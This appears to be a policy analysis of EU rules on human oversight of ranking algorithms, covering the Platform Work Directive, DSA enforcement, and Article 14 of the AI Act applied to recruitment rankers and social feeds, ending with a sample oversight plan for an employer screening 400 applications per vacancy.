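About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software that makes or supports decisions that significantly affect these workers, including their access to work. It would apply to a delivery app that ranks couriers to decide who gets the next order, even if the couriers are self-employed.

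Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to oversee these systems and, at least every two years, evaluate how "individual decisions" affect the people who work through the platforms. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation, which must cover working conditions and equal treatment where relevant. They must have enough staff for this work, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and cannot dismiss or punish those staff for doing it. Platforms must send information about the evaluation to workers' representatives, and give it to workers and the authorities on request.

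If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of an audit but not to act on them.

An evaluation of this kind can detect small disadvantages that add up. Losing one delivery costs a courier a few euros, probably too little to count as a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. But an evaluation might find that couriers over 50 received 15% fewer offers per hour than younger couriers in the same areas. Workers' representatives could then ask which part of the ranking rule caused the gap and whether the platform has a good reason for it.

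A platform that retrained its ranker every week would use about 100 versions in the two years between evaluations. Since the directive uses the word "regularly", representatives could reasonably argue for an evaluation after every major change.

The directive's preamble also excludes sites that display available service providers without organising their work. A site that ranks self-employed cleaners for customers might therefore fall outside the directive, even though the Commission's draft guidelines treat such a ranking as high-risk under the AI Act.

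Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their state has done so. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December, all of these except Lithuania. Around ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Late states risk fines, but this gives their workers no rights in the meantime. Even in the four states that met the deadline, platforms may not have to complete their first evaluations until late 2028, so it is too early to know whether these evaluations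 change how platforms rank workers.

### Vague duties and slow cases

Supervising the whole system works well for harm that no single output reveals. The Commission could challenge TikTok's feed without identifying one video that TikTok should have removed, and a change to the ranking rule would affect every user in the EU. This approach also makes the company responsible for the rule it chose. Green's main worry about human oversight was that front-line reviewers would take the blame instead.

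But companies may not know in advance what the law requires, as Julian Morgan objects in response to the findings against Meta in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to foresee how it would apply. The DSA requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, but does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines on such designs after a public consultation, as it did for the protection of minors, but has not. Morgan agrees that the harm is serious, but expects the lack of guidance to count against the Commission in court.

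This objection seems stronger against the changes the Commission wants than against its findings on risk assessment. The DSA expressly requires platforms to consider their recommenders, and TikTok's own report listed repeated exposure as a risk, so TikTok can hardly argue that it could not have known it had to measure this. It can argue more plausibly that nobody could have understood "effective mitigation measures" to include a duty to stop using viewing time.

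More specific laws would reduce the uncertainty. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, under which platforms could no longer base what they recommend to children "solely" on engagement signals. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. But the word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid, as it has in rules on automated decisions. A platform could give stated preferences 1% of the weight and argue that it no longer relied on engagement alone.

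Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, and Ströbele Romero notes that the DSA sets no deadlines for such cases. The Commission's final decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, a decision on Instagram and Facebook would come in December 2027 and one on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028, before any appeals. These cases could take longer, because the decision against X concerned narrower duties on verification badges, advertising records and data access. The Amsterdam court ruled against Meta less than six months after campaigners first complained about its non-profiling option, but the DSA sets out the duty to offer that option more precisely.

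The Commission may get changes sooner by negotiating. The DSA allows a company to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, and TikTok settled a case about advertising transparency this way in December 2025. Morgan regards the findings against Meta as an opening offer in a negotiation of this kind. A settlement could protect users years before a court ruled, but the parties would negotiate most of it in private, and the courts might never clarify what the law requires. If the Commission accepts commitments on a recommender, it should at least make the company publish regular measurements of the harm the changes are meant to reduce.

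### Auditors whom the platform pays

The DSA's independence rules prevent some conflicts of interest, but a platform still chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. Vague duties make such conclusions easier to avoid, since an auditor can confirm that a platform assessed a risk without asking whether it measured the right thing. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 of "audit-washing", in which platforms could use audits to make their practices look legitimate.

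They proposed building each audit around specific scenarios. The auditor first studies the platform and decides whom to involve, such as engineers, researchers and representatives of the people affected. The auditor then turns an abstract risk into a testable claim by specifying who might be harmed, how, and which part of the platform might cause the harm. Next, the auditor chooses a measurement. Finally, the auditor reports the results in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and recommends changes.

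For TikTok, a scenario could concern 15-year-olds who have watched five dieting videos on For You. The auditor would use logs or test accounts to measure how many more dieting videos the feed showed them in the next hour. Repeating the test each year would show whether TikTok's safeguards had improved, and running it on Instagram would let the auditor compare the two platforms. The scenario has to specify a particular feed because one platform may have several recommenders. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend content, each with its own development team and objectives.

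A regulator could choose some of the scenarios and keep them secret until the test, which would make it harder for a paid auditor to pick easy ones. Researchers with access to internal data could then check the results. The platform does not pay these researchers, but they still rely on it for complete and accurate data.

### Remedies for one badly ranked person

Risk assessments and audits do not give anyone a right to a higher ranking. The author of a post ranked 40th cannot use Article 34 to have it moved up, and a fine on TikTok would not go to the teenagers who saw the harmful videos. Article 54 of the DSA allows users to seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, but they would have to prove that the recommendations caused it, which would be difficult without the platform's records of what it showed and why.

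The Platform Work Directive gives individuals more help. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the right to human review of significant decisions among the directive's protections. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation and a review of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

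These rights are more useful against a closed account than against a low ranking. A courier may not know that the app ranked them fifth for an order, and the explanation might be that four others were closer to the restaurant. That explanation could be true for every order even if the app gave older couriers less work overall. Those couriers would need the results of the platform's evaluation to show that their lost orders were part of a pattern.

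## Applying Article 14 to ranked outputs, clause by clause

Unlike the Platform Work Directive, Article 14 of the AI Act does not separate the review of one person's case from the evaluation of the whole system. It requires providers to give overseers five abilities, but *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act never defines what people must oversee. For the employer with 400 applications, it could be one applicant's place, one list, the ranking rule or the pattern across vacancies. The table shows what each ability could mean for each of these.

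| Ability | One place | One list | The ranking rule | The pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Notice a misread CV | Notice 20 near-identical applicants | Know the inputs, the weights and the jobs tested | Track how many suitable people fall below the cut-off |
| (b) Resist automation bias | Judge an application before seeing its rank | Read some applications below the cut-off | Question a change even if test scores improve | Check how far ranks sway recruiters |
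| (c) Interpret | Know that 20th and 21st may be a tie | Know that the order compares only these applicants | Know what the score predicts | Tell a fault from chance |
| (d) Not use, override or reverse | Move an applicant, displacing another | Discard the list | Reject or undo a change | Stop using the ranker for one kind of job |
| (e) Intervene or stop | – | Halt before invitations go out | Return to an earlier version | Suspend the ranker everywhere |

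Only one cell in the table is empty, because there is nothing to stop in a single place in the ranking. No one person could do everything in the table. The recruiter deals with individual places and lists, the provider controls the ranking rule, and only someone who sees many vacancies can monitor the pattern across them. Article 14 seems to allow the work to be divided, since it refers to the "natural persons" who oversee a system and does not say that one of them must do it all.

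Corrêa and colleagues note that the provider has to choose oversight measures before it knows how a deployer will use the system, and that the Act does not expressly require the two to cooperate at that stage. Because the work is divided, the provider may not know that the recruiter opens only 20 applications, and the employer may not know how much weight the ranker gives to an unbroken career.

### The case that the duty is incoherent

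Clause (d) is the best evidence for critics who say Article 14 suits single decisions better than rankings. It requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in "any particular situation". That works for a refused loan, which a bank employee can review and approve without looking at other applications. But if a system ranks an applicant 57th out of 400, whether that rank is right depends on the other 399 applicants.

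Reversing the system's output may also defeat the purpose of Article 14, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Moving one applicant up can push another below the cut-off. If both have an equal right to fair treatment, the overseer has protected one at the expense of the other.

A recruiter sees at least the top of every ranked list, but nobody could look at every list that a large feed produces. If Article 14 requires someone to be ready to reverse each output, a large feed could never comply, and a recruitment ranker could comply only if someone read all 400 applications.

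### The case that it is coherent

The rest of the article is mostly about systems rather than individual outputs. Paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. Clause (a) covers monitoring its operation and detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and performance is unexpected only compared with what the system usually does. Oversight measures must also be proportionate to the risks and context, which suggests that not every output needs the same check.

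Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm each remote biometric match, which supports the reading that paragraph 4 does not require a person to confirm every output. If paragraph 4 already required that, paragraph 5 would add only the second person. It is more natural to conclude that the legislators deliberately required confirmation of each result for only one kind of system.

Recital 73, which explains Article 14 in the Act's preamble, supports the same reading. It says that people should be able to oversee how systems function and that the systems' impacts should be "addressed over the system's lifecycle". It also mentions helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which allows for a decision not to intervene. A recital can only help interpret an article, though, and cannot add to it.

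Clause (d) is also easier to apply to a ranked list than it looks. A "particular situation" can be a whole vacancy, such as one for a job unlike any the provider tested, and the "output" can be the whole list. The clause lets overseers disregard that list without knowing the correct order. The recruiter can also read the application from the applicant in 57th place without changing anyone's rank.

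The coherent reading is better, but it lets an employer comply even if nobody looks at most applicants. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the employer checks the ranker in other ways.

### Regulators' guidance

The guidance is less favourable to system-level oversight than the text of Article 14. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even if there are many. AESIA does not particularly recommend letting a system act and reviewing the results afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. The guide is not binding, and AESIA wrote it before the Digital Omnibus changed the Act.

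AESIA illustrates its advice with an insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments. A doctor can approve one insulin dose without considering other patients' doses. It is unclear what "each action" would mean for a ranker. If it means producing a list, one approval per vacancy is enough. If it means leaving an application unread, the recruiter has to validate 380 actions, which means reading every application.

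The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts sampling where reviewing every decision is impractical. It warns that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened and leaves people outside the sample without help. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, closer checks where risk is high or confidence is low, and openness about the method. The EDPS also states that the paper is not a legal interpretation, so an employer cannot cite it as proof that sampling satisfies Article 14.

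Recruitment allows a compromise between the two. The employer can take its sample after the ranker produces the list but before anyone sends invitations. If the sample reveals a problem, the recruiter can still read further, and no applicant has yet lost an interview. This partly addresses AESIA's concern about irreversible harm, though applicants outside the sample still depend on the employer to act on what it finds.

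### Proving automation bias

Clause (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this appears to be the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an on-screen warning is not enough to comply, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to check whether the warning works.

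Many causes of the bias are outside the provider's control. A provider can design the screen and write the instructions, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must handle in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think that deployers too have a duty under Article 26 to address the bias, although that article does not mention automation bias.

Automation bias is hard to prove in court. One decision is rarely enough evidence, since a recruiter who agreed with the software may simply have thought it was right. Repeating the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and how quickly they made their decisions.

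For a ranked list, records of reading time reveal only part of the problem. If a recruiter went through 20 applications in four minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that the recruiter read them. But the log has no reading times for the other 380 applications. Even a recruiter who is fully aware of automation bias may leave those unread because the employer allows time for only 20.

It can also be hard to tell whether a decision is biased, because a biased decision is one that departs from the right decision, which may be unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example in which ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's interview rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's limit of 80%. The employer might still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. The groups are also too small to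 support a conclusion, since inviting one more woman would make the rates equal.

An employer can get better evidence of whether ranks influence recruiters by having them record a verdict on each application before they see its rank, and letting them change it afterwards. If recruiters change 90 of 1,600 verdicts in a year, and 80 of those changes bring the verdict closer to the ranking, the ranks clearly influence them. The employer can learn this without knowing who the best applicants were, but cannot conclude that the influence was harmful, because the ranker may have been right.

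The Act's focus on automation bias could encourage the opposite mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems in ways that lead people to override them too often. In a ranking, an unnecessary override can push another applicant off the shortlist.

Complying with Article 14 also does not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue, based on the SCHUFA ruling, that a decision can still count as automated if the software's result largely determined it, even when the person responsible knows about automation bias. On that view, training the recruiter would not change whether the decisions about the 380 unread applicants count as automated.

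### Checklists and tests of overseers

An inspector could check oversight with a list of questions, such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts this with an empirical test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers measure whether they notice its errors and override the right outputs. A checklist takes few resources, but an inspector using one can approve oversight that does not work. A test measures whether the oversight works, but it needs specialists, its results may not apply elsewhere, and it may need repeating whenever the software or the staff change.

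The paper suggests combining checklists and tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. It also warns that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. An employer can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand what result would count as a failure.

Punzi and colleagues worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to develop a detailed checklist toolkit for recruitment. It has 488 questions for providers, 40 of them on Article 14. These include whether overseers can adjust rankings, how the system logs overrides, and what happens to applications it has already processed when someone stops it. An employer that stops a faulty ranker can easily forget that it also has to decide what to do about the shortlists the ranker has already produced.

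It also matters whether the system withholds its output when it is very uncertain. Unless a person then reads the application, leaving an applicant unranked is as bad for them as ranking them last.

None of the toolkit's 40 questions covers whether anyone reads applications below the cut-off. It does have questions about whether the provider logs borderline cases, such as an applicant just below a cut-off, and whether the instructions explain how to treat nearly identical scores. These are good questions, but the toolkit sets no pass marks, so a provider could answer all of them honestly and still sell a ranker that nobody oversees well. Punzi and colleagues leave measuring the toolkit's effectiveness to future work.

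Planting errors is a fairly inexpensive way to test whether people notice wrong outputs. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode for this, but only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could cause a real one. The EDPS describes a bolder practice from X-ray screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats during the operators' work and tells them at once whether they noticed. Fake job applications would do less harm than a fake insulin dose, and an employer can avoid even that harm by running the test on an old vacancy.

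The employer needs to plant two kinds of error in a ranking. The first, putting five unsuitable applicants in the top 20, tests the recruiter. The employer also needs to move ten suitable applicants below the cut-off to test the procedure, because a recruiter who reads only the top 20 cannot find them, however careful they are. A random sample of 60 from the other 380 applicants would include at least one of the ten 82% of the time, while a sample of 12 would do so only 28% of the time.

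Employers can also monitor oversight through routine figures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is for EU institutions, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to companies too. The law firm lists measures such as what share of errors people detect, how quickly they react and how often they override the system. It points out that if people almost never override the software, it could be excellent or they could be trusting it too much.

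It is unclear what counts as overriding a ranked list. Rejecting the applicant ranked 18th does not contradict the ranking, which only gives the applicant's position relative to the others. If the recruiter invites five people, one workable measure is how many of them ranked outside the top five.

### The unfinished European standard

A European standard could eventually settle some of these questions. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to ask for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

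Human oversight was originally due to share the first part of the standard with logging and transparency. By May 2026, the draft of that part, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Oversight now has its own part, EN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). No final version appears to have been published by early December.

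According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's page on the draft, the standard will contain both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set the number of applications an employer should read below a cut-off. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias. They call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

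### An oversight plan for 400 applications

An employer does not have to wait for the standard. Suppose it fills 50 vacancies a year, each with 400 applications. For each vacancy, the recruiter reads the ranker's top 20 applications and 12 drawn at random from the rest, including any that a filter removed. The screen mixes the 32 and hides their ranks until the recruiter has recorded a verdict on each. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a provider's design can prevent this by showing the output too early, so the employer should check the screen before buying the software.

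| Who | Task | When to act | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Read 32 applications per vacancy without seeing ranks | If any of the 12 is suitable, read 21st to 60th before inviting anyone | Verdicts before and after seeing ranks; reading times |
| Second reader | Judge 3 of the 32 independently | If more than 6 of 30 verdicts differ, clarify what "suitable" means | Both verdicts |
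| Overseer | Add up the random samples from the last 10 vacancies | If 5 or more of the 120 are suitable, suspend the ranker | The count and the decision |
| Overseer | Compare women's and men's chances of reaching the top 20 over 20 vacancies | If one rate is below 80% of the other, investigate | Both rates; number of people whose sex is unknown |
| Provider | Announce each new version and run paired-input tests on it | If a group signal moves people across the cut-off more than neutral rewording does, keep the old version | Version, tests and results |
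| Head of recruitment | Decide whether to restart a suspended ranker | When someone has found and corrected the fault | Reasons, and who gave approval |

A sample of 12 is weak evidence about one vacancy. If the ranker has left 26 suitable people below the cut-off, as in the earlier example, the sample will include at least one of them only 58% of the time. Combining the samples from ten vacancies gives much stronger evidence. If the ranker misses 26 people in every vacancy, the chance of finding at least five of them across the ten samples is 92%. If it misses only five each time, the chance is about 2%, so the employer would rarely suspend a ranker that works fairly well.

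The limit for women and men also allows for chance. If 200 equally suitable women and 200 equally suitable men apply for every vacancy, a fair ranker would break the limit in about 2% of 20-vacancy periods. The overseer should investigate before suspending anything, because the applicants may differ in relevant ways.

When the provider releases a new version, the employer should sample 60 applications instead of 12 for each of the first three vacancies. If none of the 180 is suitable, the new version is probably missing no more than about six suitable people per vacancy on average. The larger samples take 12 extra hours to review, and at 50 vacancies a year the check takes about three weeks to complete. A provider that retrained the ranker weekly would therefore replace each version before the employer had finished checking it, so the contract should limit updates, perhaps to two a year plus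 urgent corrections.

For an ordinary vacancy, the recruiter spends an extra hour and the second reader 15 minutes. That adds up to about 63 hours a year, slightly less than it would take to read every application for two vacancies. The employer also has to allow for the reading that the samples trigger, which can take up to 3 hours and 20 minutes each time.

The overseer needs the authority to suspend the ranker without asking the person who bought it. The employer also needs a fallback ready, such as the random reading described earlier. The employer should keep each original ranking and its scores, along with the records in the table, and note who lost a place whenever someone overrode the ranking. Six months of logs, the legal minimum, would cover only about 25 vacancies, so the employer should keep the totals for longer, without names.

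The plan relies on many similar vacancies. An employer that hires once a year cannot combine samples, and would have to read at least 60 of the 380 applications or do without a ranker. Since Article 14 requires proportionate measures, a small employer might argue that it should do less, but each of its applicants has as much to lose as an applicant to a large company.

### If Article 14 applied to a feed

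If the European Parliament's 2023 proposal had become law, Article 14 would also apply to the feed with three billion impressions a day. Clause (a) would work well because staff could monitor the feed through samples, holdout groups and exposure metrics. Clause (e) would also work if the company had tested a fallback such as newest-first order.

Clause (c) would work in part. An engineer can explain that a post ranked first because the model predicted a reply, and can warn colleagues that a high rank does not make a post important or true. But the engineer may not be able to explain why the model predicted a reply from that user.

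Clause (b), on automation bias, would rarely apply to a feed. It mainly concerns systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, and nobody at the company decides whether to follow the feed's ranking of a post. Users choose what to read, but they are not overseers. The clause might be useful when staff approve a new weight because a test looks good, or when they trust a language model's labels. Otherwise, a company could hold yearly training on automation bias without changing what users see.

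Clause (d) would fail for single impressions because a user has already seen a post by the time anyone could review it. A recruiter, by contrast, can return to an unread application until someone gets the job. The clause would still make sense for posts and ranking rules, since a moderator can keep a post out of later feeds and an engineer can undo a change to the ranking rule. A regulator that insisted on applying the clause to every impression would in effect ban ranked feeds.

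Paragraph 2 would cover some of the feed's harms more clearly than others. Repeated dieting videos can damage a teenager's health, and risks to health are among those that oversight must reduce. A general increase in political hostility is harder to describe as a risk to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas the Digital Services Act expressly covers effects on democratic processes.

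The division of duties between provider and deployer would also stop working as a check. In recruitment, an employer can question the provider's instructions, refuse an update or change supplier. A platform that builds its own ranker has both roles, so it would write the instructions, follow them and decide whether the system was dangerous enough to suspend.
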